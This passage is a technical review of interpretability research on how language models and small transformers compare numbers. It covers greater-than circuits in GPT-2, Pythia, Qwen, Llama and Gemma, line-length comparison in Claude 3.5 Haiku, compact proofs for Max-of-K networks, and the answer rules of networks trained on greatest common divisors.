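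A transcoder that reproduces a model's outputs perfectly could still misrepresent the steps that produce them. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the penalty on active features encourages cross-layer transcoders to skip steps in the middle layers. If a real circuit has two steps, a transcoder can reproduce its output with one feature that writes directly to the later layer. This affects how to read the heatmap for feature 425104, which is in layer 8 but also writes to MLPs 9, 10 and 11. The heatmap includes what the feature writes to those MLPs, so it isn't evidence that MLP 8 promotes later years, and the original study found no such preference in MLP 8's direct output.

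The same penalty may explain the very narrow features. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrowness probably results from how sparse transcoders learn to represent a computation. They report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. For example, there is evidence that some language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition show separate features for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table. A feature that fires only for the start year 11 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 small itself uses a lookup table for greater-than.

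## Number comparison in other language models

The most direct way to test whether the greater-than circuit is unique to GPT-2 small is to give other models the same year-span sentences.

### The year-span task in the Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia, a family of open language models. Pythia's developers saved 154 copies of each model during training on 300 billion tokens, so researchers can see when an ability appears and whether its circuit changes afterwards. Tigges and colleagues tested models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion.

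They used 200 sentences from the original generator, with the same 01 replacements, and scored the edges with EAP-IG. For each saved copy, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's probability difference.

All but the smallest model ended training with about the same score, and those with at least 160 million parameters learned the task at about the same rate. In most of them, induction heads emerged soon after the first 2 billion tokens, and the greater-than ability appeared immediately afterwards. Successor heads emerged at around the same time. The GPT-2 circuit seems to contain both types of head, and Tigges and colleagues used path patching to confirm that Pythia's circuits do too.

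The heads that support an ability can change during training while the ability stays the same. In Pythia-160m, the main successor head, a5.h9, stopped acting as a successor head towards the end of training, just as a11.h0 began to act more strongly as one. A list of heads, such as the one for GPT-2 small, may therefore describe a model only as it was when training stopped.

The evidence about Pythia's MLPs is weaker. The researchers tested whether an MLP gives valid years a higher average logit than invalid ones. An MLP that ignored the start year and raised each year's logit in proportion to its last two digits would always pass this test. For a war that began in 1732, the valid endings average 66 and the invalid ones 16, and the gap is also 50 for any other start year. In GPT-2 small, the boundary in the MLPs' output moves with the start year, but comparing averages can't show whether that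 happens in Pythia.

Tigges and colleagues also measured whether a circuit's whole algorithm stays the same during training, but only for the name-completing task. For greater-than, they report a correlation of 0.9 between model size and the number of components in the circuit. They think more heads perform the same role in larger models. They acknowledge that all the Pythia models share an architecture and a training set-up, so the similarities might not extend to other model families.

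### Yes-or-no comparison in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, compared six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters: four from Alibaba's Qwen family, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Google's Gemma family. Their prompts were questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and every model got at least 98% of them right. For patching, they swapped the two numbers, which reverses the correct answer, and measured the change in the gap between the logits of "Yes" and "No".

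The clearest results come from Qwen2.5-3b, where a24.h5 and a24.h7 had by far the largest effects. They ranked first and second whether the numbers had two, four or eight digits, and their effects grew with the number of digits. The effect of a24.h5 rose from 0.27 with two digits to 0.37 with four and 0.47 with eight.

Bhardia and colleagues then used path patching to trace what feeds these heads. The strongest connections came from a20.h12, with an effect of 0.149 through a24.h5 and 0.105 through a24.h7. Another head, a19.h0, feeds a20.h12.

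They also calculated how much individual MLP neurons contribute directly to the two answers. The neuron with the largest contribution, in layer 30, favours "Yes", and the next largest, in layer 31, favours "No". Of all the heads, a24.h5 contributes most to the "Yes" neuron and a24.h7 most to the "No" neuron. So the signal in Qwen2.5-3b seems to pass from a20.h12 to the two heads in layer 24, and from there to neurons that favour one answer or the other.

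Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a highly consistent circuit structure, in which a few heads write the signal. They found that the signal appears earlier in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 and is spread over many components. The table shows the effects of the strongest heads on four-digit comparisons. The last column gives the strongest head's effect divided by the sum of the ten largest, a rough measure of concentration.

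| Model | Strongest head | Second strongest head | Strongest head's share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3b | a24.h5 (0.37) | a24.h7 (0.20) | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7b | a18.h15 (0.22) | a20.h1 (0.13) | 21% |
| Qwen3-1.7b | a17.h1 (0.32) | a17.h11 (0.28) | 21% |
| Qwen3-4b | a22.h5 (0.33) | a23.h0 (0.17) | 32% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | a15.h4 (0.23) | a13.h21 (0.09) | 34% |
| Gemma2-9b-instruct | a25.h8 (0.08) | a38.h14 (0.07) | 16% |

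None of Gemma's heads stands out, but Llama's strongest head has more than two and a half times the effect of its next strongest. By this measure, Llama is more concentrated than three of the four Qwen models. The researchers nevertheless grouped Llama with Gemma as having no sharply distinguished heads, so they ran path patching only on the Qwen models. They therefore can't say whether path patching would have found a chain of heads in Llama.

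The connections within the Qwen family also vary more than the conclusion suggests. Qwen3-1.7b has a clear chain from a13.h11 to a15.h9 (effect 0.40), and from there to a17.h1 (0.25) and a17.h11 (0.15). In Qwen2.5-7b, no connection has an effect above 0.07. In Qwen3-4b, the strongest connection has an effect of 0.02 and starts from a22.h6, which isn't among that model's ten strongest heads. That label could be a misprint for a22.h5, but the connection would still be very weak. The claim that a few heads pass a signal along a definite route therefore has good support in two of the four models.

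The residual stream provides better evidence for a difference between the families. Bhardia and colleagues used PCA to see where the vectors for "Yes" questions separate from those for "No" questions. In the Qwen models, the two groups were not yet separate in the input to the layer containing the strongest head. In Llama, they were already separate in the input to layer 13, two layers before a15.h4. In Gemma, they began to separate around layer 18, well before the strongest head in layer 25, and moved further apart in later layers. The strongest heads in Llama and Gemma must be passing on or amplifying a signal that already exists.

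It is still unclear what creates the signal. In Llama the separation seems to arise in layer 12, so a natural next step would be to patch the parts of that layer. The researchers say that Llama and Gemma may contain a greater-than circuit that is too widely distributed for their methods to find, and they suggest using sparse autoencoders to look for it. The same search gave different results in different model families, but the researchers did not identify the mechanism that Llama or Gemma uses.

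### A signal for "greater than" or for "Yes"

Bhardia and colleagues call what the Qwen heads write a "greater than" signal, but their patching experiments can't distinguish a head that encodes which number is larger from one that encodes which word to say. The correct answer is "Yes" for all of their normal prompts and "No" whenever the numbers are swapped, so both kinds of head would give the same results.

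Turning the sign around would distinguish the two, as these four prompts show:

| Prompt | Is the first number larger? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is 1987 > 1923? | Yes | Yes |
| Is 1923 > 1987? | No | No |
| Is 1923 < 1987? | No | Yes |
| Is 1987 < 1923? | Yes | No |

The study used only the first two kinds. If a24.h5 encodes the comparison, its output for the third prompt should resemble its output for the second, because the first number is smaller in both. If it encodes the answer, that output should instead resemble its output for the first prompt.

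Bhardia and colleagues report no prompts with "<" and no other control that would separate the comparison from the answer. They also steered the models by adding a vector along the main direction in a head's output, but this can't separate the two either, because pushing a model towards "Yes" would work equally well whether the direction represented "the first number is larger" or simply "say yes". They say the signal may be specific to this task and propose testing it on comparisons of size or weight. Those tests would need the same control, because "Is an elephant heavier than a mouse?" also has the answer "Yes".

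The neurons are even harder to interpret as parts of a comparison, because a neuron that raises the logit of "Yes" late in the network might do so for any question whose answer is yes, including one about geography. Nobody has yet checked whether a24.h5 and a24.h7 also carry the answers to questions unrelated to numbers.

### Heads or MLPs

In GPT-2 small, the heads copy the start year and the MLPs do most of the comparison. In the Qwen models, the heads appear to do the comparison, and the MLPs appear only to put the result into words. The models probably differ partly because the two tasks are different.

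A yes-or-no question supplies both numbers and needs one binary answer. If the residual stream held the two numbers y₁ and y₂ along separate directions, the output matrix could produce the answer without any further computation:

logit of "Yes" − logit of "No" = c × (y₁ − y₂)

where c is a positive constant. The year-span sentence supplies only one number, and the model has to adjust the logits of a hundred possible endings so that the boundary falls in the right place.

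The tasks also differ in where the comparison can happen. A war sentence ends at the "17", and GPT-2 makes its prediction there. In "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", several tokens follow the second number. A model could compare the numbers right after reading the second one, and heads could later carry the result to the end of the prompt. Bhardia and colleagues report patching results only for the last position. There, a head that fetches a finished result looks the same as a head that does the comparison, because in both cases the signal is absent before the head and present after it.

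*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* describes a model that compares the numbers early. The researchers gave it one worked example to show the format, then asked it to compare two numbers. They found that it encodes the size of each number along a single direction, which is different for each of the two positions. Head a14.h14 attends to the first number, whatever its value, and copies it to the position of the second. The copied information and the second number then add up in the residual stream.

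At this point the formula above would be roughly enough, but the model's MLP neurons first make local comparisons, each covering a particular range of numbers or of combinations of numbers. This is much closer to GPT-2 small than the Qwen results are, because in both cases a head copies one number and then many neurons each handle part of the range. The study shows that a language model can use its MLPs to compare two given numbers, but it doesn't show that Qwen does, since Bhardia and colleagues tested different models. To find out, researchers would have to patch Qwen's MLPs at the position of the second number.

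Probe results also suggest that some models compute a comparison in addition to storing the two sizes. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), researchers trained probes on seven open models to estimate the logarithm of each number in a prompt, then compared the two estimates to predict which number was larger. Accuracy fell when the numbers differed by less than a factor of 2, and it was no better than chance when they differed by less than about 15%, as with 1923 and 1987, which differ by 3%.

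Probes trained to predict which number was larger generally did better on close pairs, and much better in four of the seven models. According to the paper, these four models are presumably making the comparison the prompt asks for. The other three might be making it in a form the probes can't read. As with any probing result, the models may not use the information the probes recover.

### A Llama model that judges 9.11 larger than 9.8

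Decimals are harder for language models to compare than whole numbers. Several models have wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.8, perhaps because they compare the digits after the decimal point as the whole numbers 11 and 8. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) connects such errors with earlier research by Levy and Geva, who argued that language models represent numbers digit by digit and not by their overall value. This would fit with Bhardia and colleagues' finding that models of all sizes were sensitive to the most significant digit.

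Sandoval studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered a number-comparison question incorrectly in a chat or question-and-answer format but correctly in a simpler format. When he ran the model on a prompt that failed and replaced the output of the layer 10 attention heads with their output from a prompt that worked, the model answered correctly. Replacing the attention heads' output in layer 9 or layer 11 didn't help, and replacing all of layer 10's output, including the MLP's, produced gibberish.

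He also claims that the even-numbered heads of layer 10 do numerical comparison and the odd-numbered ones do not. According to the paper, any eight of the 16 even heads repaired the error completely, while seven or fewer never did. This would be remarkable. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't affect the result, and nothing obvious in training would make every second head alike.

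The evidence is too weak to support the claim. The paper reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks its most likely token. Repeating one prompt at that setting gives the same answer each time, so the trials amount to a single observation. Sandoval also tried five pairs of decimals. The error appeared in two of them, and the repair worked for 9.8 and 9.11 but failed for 10.9 and 10.11.

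Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It describes testing every combination of one to 16 heads from each group 50 times, which would take about 6.5 million runs, but it reports a total of only "more than 3,000" trials. For several other models, it gives error rates such as 95% and 25% from ten runs each, but ten runs can only give multiples of 10%. An appendix also lists the question-and-answer prompt as the one that works, although it fails in the main text. The effect of layer 10 on one pair of numbers may still be real, but the division into even and odd heads needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

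### Comparing lengths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Language models also compare quantities that don't appear as numerals. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text wrapped at a fixed width. Suppose earlier lines suggest a limit of 50 characters and the current line has 42. The word "tin" and the space before it would bring the total to 46, so it fits. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

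The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to estimate all of these lengths. It then compares the current count with the line width, and the space left with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues found that it makes these two comparisons in different ways.

Attention heads make the first comparison. The model represents the character count as a position along a twisting curve in about six dimensions of the residual stream, and the line width as a position along a similar curve. Attention heads take the dot product of query and key vectors, and here the query depends on the current count and the key on the line width. Certain heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

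A circle is enough to show why this works, although the real curves are more complicated. Put the count i at an angle of θi, and put the width k at an angle of θ(k − ε), where ε is a fixed offset. The dot product of the two unit vectors is

cos(θi) × cos(θ(k − ε)) + sin(θi) × sin(θ(k − ε)) = cos(θ(i − k + ε))

As long as all the lengths fit within half a turn of the circle, the dot product is largest when the width k exceeds the count i by ε. With ε = 5 and a width of 50, the head attends most strongly to the previous line break when the count is 45. The same head works for any width. If the model stored each length as a single number along a line, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, so it would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the boundary.

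One boundary head isn't enough to estimate how many characters are left. For example, one head gave similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. Other heads have different offsets and respond most clearly over other distances, so the sum of the heads' outputs gives a good estimate over the whole range.

The second comparison is simpler. Near its end, the network represents the number of characters left, i, and the length of the next word, j, in almost perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary through these dimensions separates the cases where i − j is negative, and the word doesn't fit, from those where it does. This is essentially the formula given earlier for yes-or-no questions. On real text, the boundary scored 0.91 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) at distinguishing places with a line break from places without one.

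Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these representations. Removing the dimensions that hold the character count greatly increased the model's errors where the next token was a line break, and had little effect elsewhere. Replacing the vector for the true count with the average vector for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break. They got the same results for the number of characters left. Hanna and colleagues looked for this kind of causal evidence in GPT-2's ordered year vectors and mostly failed to find it.

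The heads in GPT-2's year-span circuit mainly contribute the year they copy, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku, how strongly a boundary head attends is itself the result of a comparison. Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses a second method for the next word in the same task. Even one model is therefore unlikely to use a single circuit for comparing all quantities. GPT-2 small's use of different heads and MLPs for "17YY is smaller than 17" was an earlier hint of this.

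## Proofs about small networks that pick the largest number

A single attention head can pick the largest number in a list by attending more strongly to larger numbers, much as the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku compare lengths. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used the weights of very small networks that do this to prove a lower bound on their accuracy.

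In the task, called Max-of-K, the network receives a list of K whole numbers and should output the largest. In the main experiment, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. Each network has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random lists. On average, the networks got 99.92% of all possible lists right. Another 604 networks learned the task for lists of 5, 10 or 20 numbers.

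### How one head chooses a maximum

Each number is one token, and the network gives its answer at the last position. The head gives every token in the list a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. In the trained networks, a token's score depends almost entirely on the size of its number. The head then raises each number's logit roughly in proportion to the attention on that number.

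Suppose the score is twice the token and the list is 3, 7, 5. The scores are 6, 14 and 10, so

attention on 7 = e¹⁴ / (e⁶ + e¹⁴ + e¹⁰) = 1 / (e⁻⁸ + 1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.982

The 7 gets about 98.2% of the attention, the 5 gets 1.8% and the 3 gets 0.03%. The head copies almost only the 7, so the 7 has the highest logit. The exponential in softmax turns a small difference in size into a large ratio of attention, so no neuron has to compare 7 with 5.

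In the trained networks, scores rise more gently than in this example, by about 1.24 for each step in token size, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. At that rate, the 7 in the same list would get 92% of the attention.

To check this account, Gross and colleagues removed the part of the scores that depends on position, which left accuracy essentially unchanged (99.93%). They also split the table of scores, which has an entry for every pair of final token and attended token, into separate patterns. The strongest pattern, in which the score rises with the size of the attended token, was about 620 times as strong as the next. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest of the four numbers is that small in only about 0.01% of lists.

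### Why close numbers are hard

Attention depends on the gaps between numbers, so telling 63 from 62 is as hard as telling 8 from 7. At the trained networks' slope, the 7 in the list 7, 6, 6, 6 would get only 53% of the attention, and the three 6s together would get 47%. With a fourth 6, the 6s together would get more than half, but the lists have only four numbers.

About 6% of all lists contain the number just below their maximum. Since the networks fail on only 0.08% of lists, they must get nearly 99% of these right. Close numbers are a bigger problem for proving that the networks' answers are right, because attending to a token changes the logits of other numbers as well as its own.

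In the network that the researchers examined most closely, full attention on the maximum usually puts its logit at least 7 above any other. Full attention on a different token could, in the worst case, put a wrong answer about 43 ahead. If that token is one below the maximum, it gets about a third of the maximum's attention, which reduces the 43 to about 13. That is still more than 7, so a proof has to account for which logits the token affects. If the token is three below the maximum, the 43 shrinks to only 1.1, and which logits it affects hardly matters.

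### Checking fewer cases

The theorem has the form "this network picks the largest number in at least a fraction b of all lists". The obvious proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million lists and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. For lists of 20 numbers it would take about 2¹⁴⁸, which is roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

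A compact proof uses the claimed mechanism to avoid most of this work. It begins with a mathematical argument that a certain program, given the weights of any network with this architecture, never outputs a number above the network's true accuracy. The rest is a record of running that program on one network. Because the argument is short and works for every such network, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how much computation the program needs.

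One of their programs checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the final number and one other. This is enough because the head's output is a weighted average of what each token contributes, so a mixture of two other numbers can't do more harm than the worse of them would alone. For example, if the network is right on the lists made of 31, 8 and 20, and on those made of 31, 8 and 5, it must also be right on the list 20, 5, 31, 8. The program doesn't check each order of a list separately, because it assumes the least favourable effect of position.

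The program needs fewer checks because it counts many lists at once. For example, there are 3 × 31² = 2,883 lists that end in 8, contain 31 once as their maximum, and have two other numbers from 0 to 30. The program needs only 31 checks for these lists, one for each value that the two other numbers could share. If every value except 30 passes, the program counts 3 × 30² = 2,700 lists as correct and treats the remaining 183 as wrong, even if the network gets some of them right. Covering all maximums and final numbers takes about 179,000 checks.

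### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

The researchers call this proof cubic because the number of checks grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. They also wrote 100 variants of a shorter, sub-cubic proof that rely more heavily on the explanation of the network. These variants treat all numbers far enough below the maximum alike and assume those numbers make the worst possible contribution. They count a list as wrong if another number in it is too close to the maximum. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for K = 4.

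| Proof | Proven accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, with attention scores reduced to their main pattern | 67.5% | 2²² |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the error this causes | 31.6% | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof offers the best trade-off between computation and the strength of the bound. It needs about four million times less computation than running the network on every list, and its bound is less than 5 percentage points lower. The later shortcuts lower the bound a great deal and save little computation. One reason is that Gross and colleagues found no shortcut for the copying step, so the computation for that step remains however much they simplify the handling of the attention scores.

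For one network, the lists set aside because their numbers are close make up an estimated 6.9% of all lists, so most of the drop to 70% presumably comes from other worst-case assumptions. For example, suppose two terms in a calculation are y and −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. Their sum is always 0, but a worst-case bound that takes the lowest value of each separately gives −10, because it uses y = 0 in the first term and y = 10 in the second. A trick that partly corrects for this raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

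The advantage over running every list grows quickly with the length of the list:

| K | Operations to run every list | Operations for the cubic proof | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 56.1% |

The cubic proofs for the longer lists ran in under two minutes. For lists of 10, the researchers also trained networks on numbers up to 127, and the cubic bound was 88.2%.

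Across all the proofs, those that use more understanding of the network have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, because a shorter description of a network usually leaves out some detail. When they compared networks using the same kind of proof, the bound was tighter where a single pattern accounted for more of the attention scores. For one kind of proof, differences in how much that pattern accounted for explained about 41% of the variation in the bounds. They take this as suggestive evidence that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound for the same amount of computation.

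### How small errors accumulate

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. After the researchers removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainder looked like noise. In the network they examined most closely, this noise changes the difference between any two scores by less than 1.85. One step in token size changes that difference by about 7, so the noise has little effect.

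But finding the 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices out, which a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. A shorter proof can instead bound each matrix separately and combine the bounds, which assumes that the worst error in each of the four matrices lines up with the worst error in the next.

| How the noise is bounded | Largest possible change in a score difference | Equivalent steps in token size |
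|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and check every entry | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them and find the most the product can stretch a vector | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Find the most each matrix can stretch a vector, then multiply the results | 43 | 6 |
| Use a cheaper measure of each matrix's size, then multiply | 2,732 | 390 |

The largest and smallest tokens are only 63 steps apart, so the last bound is useless. A better method gave a bound of 5.67 while multiplying out only some of the matrices. The version of this method that needed the least computation gave 97, or about 14 steps, and proofs using it could guarantee only about 30% accuracy.

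Extra layers make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which tries to extend compact proofs to language models, bounds the error after layer l by

ε_l ≤ K_l × ε_(l−1) + δ_l

where K_l is the most that layer l can magnify a difference in its input, and δ_l is the new error from that layer. If every layer could double an error and added only 0.01 of its own, the bound after 12 layers, the depth of GPT-2 small, would be about 41. The real errors might mostly cancel, but a proof can't rely on that without a reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short reason to be found.

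### Extensions since 2024

People wrote each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes generating them from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers of a network with one set of features. The same procedure would in principle work for any model that has a crosscoder. The bounds for whole models still guarantee nothing useful, but the paper does get informative bounds for single MLP layers, in experiments centred on a small model that writes children's stories.

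The main obstacle the paper examines is that several features act on the same neuron at once, so their effects can't simply be added. On average, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of a neuron's total input from all features. Training the crosscoder to concentrate this input raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the model's internal values. The paper also reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) applied compact proofs to networks that combine elements of a mathematical group, and that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

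*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that use existing verification software to find circuits guaranteed to agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs or across a range of patched values. The experiments used vision models, so they don't bear directly on number comparison. But guarantees over a range of patched values would address a weakness of the greater-than tests, which relied on particular replacement sentences.

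### What a proof establishes

Unlike a patching test of sufficiency, a compact proof covers every list, so it accounts for even rare failures. It also assumes that the unexplained parts of the network take the most harmful values they could have.

The guarantee covers accuracy and doesn't by itself establish the mechanism. Running a network on every possible list gives a perfect bound without explaining how the network works. A loose bound is also hard to interpret, because it may only reflect a weak proof. Some proofs guarantee barely 30% accuracy for the same networks that score 99.92%. An explanation gains support when it helps produce a proof that is both short and tight, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations on both accuracy and simplicity. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight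 into the networks.

The mathematical argument also assumes exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round at every step. The researchers expect existing methods could bound the difference, but they left this to future work.

Running GPT-2 small on every sentence from the year-span template would be an easy way to prove how often it picks a later year, but would not explain how it does so. The template has 120 nouns and at most 679 start years, which gives at most 81,480 sentences. A compact proof would have to follow the start year through MLPs and layer normalisation, neither of which the Max-of-K networks have.

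## The rules that describe a network trained on greatest common divisors

Unlike Gross and colleagues, who reasoned from their networks' weights, Charton studied only the answers his GCD networks gave, which follow a few simple rules.

### Comparing fractions and simplifying them

The GCD study began with fractions. In an early version of the paper, *Can transformers learn the greatest common divisor?*, Charton (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to decide whether one fraction is smaller than another, and it was right 99.9% of the time. But similar networks almost always failed to reduce a fraction to its lowest terms. The table shows the best accuracy from three runs of 4-layer networks on each of five tasks, with integers sampled up to 100,000.

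| Task | Base 10 | Base 30 | Base 31 | Base 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two fractions | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Divide and round down | 21.2% | 14.2% | 14.3% | 8.8% |
| Simplify a fraction | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.02% | 0.09% |
| Add two fractions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiply two fractions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the integers went up to a million, accuracy stayed at 99.9% or better on comparison but fell to 2.4% or less on division and 0.02% or less on simplification.

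Simplifying a fraction means dividing the top and bottom by their GCD. Adding or multiplying fractions ends with the same step if the answer has to be in lowest terms, but comparison and integer division don't need a GCD. Charton therefore thought the networks were probably failing to compute GCDs.

The fraction results are only weak evidence for that explanation. Integer division needs no GCD, and the networks still got most answers wrong. Adding and multiplying fractions also require exact products of large integers, which could be the real obstacle. Comparison may be easy because two random fractions are usually far apart, so the leading digits are enough to tell which is larger.

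Simplifying fractions comes closest to testing the GCD, but it is very hard. Charton made each problem by multiplying the top and bottom of a reduced fraction by a random number up to 100,000. That number is the GCD, so only one problem in a thousand has a GCD of 100 or less. He next asked a network for the GCD alone, which removes most of these complications.

### How the networks were trained and tested

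In the base experiments, Charton used his standard 4-layer network, whose internal vectors have 512 entries, and drew both integers uniformly from 1 to a million. He generated new pairs throughout training and tested the network after every 300,000 pairs, a period he calls an epoch.

Each test used two sets of 100,000 pairs. The natural test set contains random pairs like those in training, and the share the network gets right is its accuracy. Most random pairs have a very small GCD. To see why, let c be the probability that two random integers have a GCD of 1. For their GCD to be k, both must be multiples of k, which has probability 1/k², and the GCD must be 1 after dividing both by k, which has probability c. So

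P(GCD = k) = c/k²

These probabilities must add up to 1, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... equals π²/6, so c is 6/π², or about 0.608. About 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1, 15% have a GCD of 2, and 0.06% have a GCD of 32. A GCD of 97 occurs about six times in 100,000 pairs.

The second set is stratified, with about a thousand pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100. To make a pair, Charton chose a GCD k, picked two integers up to 1,000,000/k with no common divisor above 1, and multiplied both by k. For example, k = 30 with the integers 7 and 11 gives the pair (210, 330). The correct GCD count, which is the score on this set, is how many GCD values from 1 to 100 the network predicts correctly.

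Both scores varied widely with the base. The table shows the best of six experiments for some of the 20 bases.

| Base | Primes that divide it | Correct GCD count | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 81.6% |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 13 | 84.7% |
| 11 | 11 | 2 | 61.8% |
| 12 | 2, 3 | 19 | 91.5% |
| 15 | 3, 5 | 9 | 71.7% |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 27 | 94.7% |
| 31 | 31 | 2 | 61.3% |
| 60 | 2, 3, 5 | 28 | 95.0% |
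| 210 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 32 | 95.5% |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 38 | 96.8% |
| 997 | 997 | 1 | 61.3% |
| 1000 | 2, 5 | 14 | 84.7% |

Writing the integers in base 31 instead of base 30 lowers the number of GCDs the network predicts correctly from 27 to 2, although the integers and their GCDs are the same. The prime factors of the base matter much more than its size. Base 1000 does about as well as base 10, which has the same prime factors, and far worse than base 30.

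### Three rules for the answers

Charton summarised the networks' answers on the stratified set in three rules:

1. A network gives the same answer to almost all pairs (99.9%) that have the same GCD, whether or not the answer is right.
2. The GCDs it gets right are all products of primes that divide the base.
3. For any other GCD, it answers with the largest value it gets right that divides the true GCD.

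In base 10, the primes are 2 and 5. The network has learned the powers of 2 up to 16 and the powers of 5 up to 25, and multiplying them gives every GCD it gets right:

| | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **× 1** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| **× 5** | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| **× 25** | 25 | 50 | 100 | over 100 | over 100 |

That makes 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 values, which matches the correct GCD count.

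The other 87 answers follow from these 13. The GCD of 210 and 330 is 30, which isn't in the table. The values in the table that divide 30 are 1, 2, 5 and 10, so the network answers 10. When the GCD is 15, it answers 5, and when the GCD is 7, it answers 1, because nothing else in the table divides 7. One can also calculate the answer directly. If 2ᵃ and 5ᵇ are the highest powers of 2 and 5 that divide the true GCD, then

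answer = 2^min(a, 4) × 5^min(b, 2)

For a GCD of 96, which is 2⁵ × 3, the formula drops the 3 and caps the power of 2 at 2⁴. This gives 16, which matches the network's output.

Charton lists the most common answer for every GCD from 1 to 100 in six bases. Some of them show how the same GCD gets different answers when only the notation changes:

| True GCD | Base 2 | Base 10 | Base 30 | Base 31 | Base 420 |
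|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 15 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| 30 | 2 | 10 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| 32 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| 49 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 62 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 31 | 2 |

For every GCD in the full lists, the network gives the same answer for at least 98.7% of the pairs with that GCD. If it were guessing or making arithmetic slips, its wrong answers would spread over many values.

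The rule about primes doesn't fully predict which GCDs a network gets right. Every GCD it gets right is a product of primes dividing the base, but the base 10 network gets 32 and 64 wrong, even though both are powers of 2. One has to look at a network's answers to find the highest power of each prime it gets right. The rule about the largest divisor makes a stronger prediction, because once the correct values are known, it determines every wrong answer.

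The consistent answers don't show that a network can tell whether two pairs have the same GCD, although Charton concludes that they do and calls this a significant achievement. The base 10 network outputs 1 for GCDs of 1, 3, 7 and 9, so its answers don't distinguish them. The base 997 network outputs 1 for nearly every pair, which satisfies the consistency rule perfectly, but 1 is the only GCD it gets right.

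A network also needs no special ability to recognise GCDs to give the same answer to all pairs with the same GCD. Any procedure that outputs the largest number on a fixed list that divides both integers will do this, because a number divides both integers exactly when it divides their GCD. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025), a study of transformers trained on another integer problem, describes the earlier result more carefully, saying that the networks sort pairs into classes that share a common divisor and that the classes depend on the base.

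### How digits reveal divisibility

If the base is a prime number, the digit test is to count zeros. A number is divisible by Bⁿ exactly when its last n digits in base B are zeros. If the two integers end in z₁ and z₂ zeros, the answer is

B^min(z₁, z₂)

In base 2, 8 is 1000 and 12 is 1100. They share two final zeros, so the predicted divisor is 2² = 4, which is correct. But 7 is 111 and 14 is 1110, which share no final zeros, so the predicted divisor is 2⁰ = 1 instead of 7.

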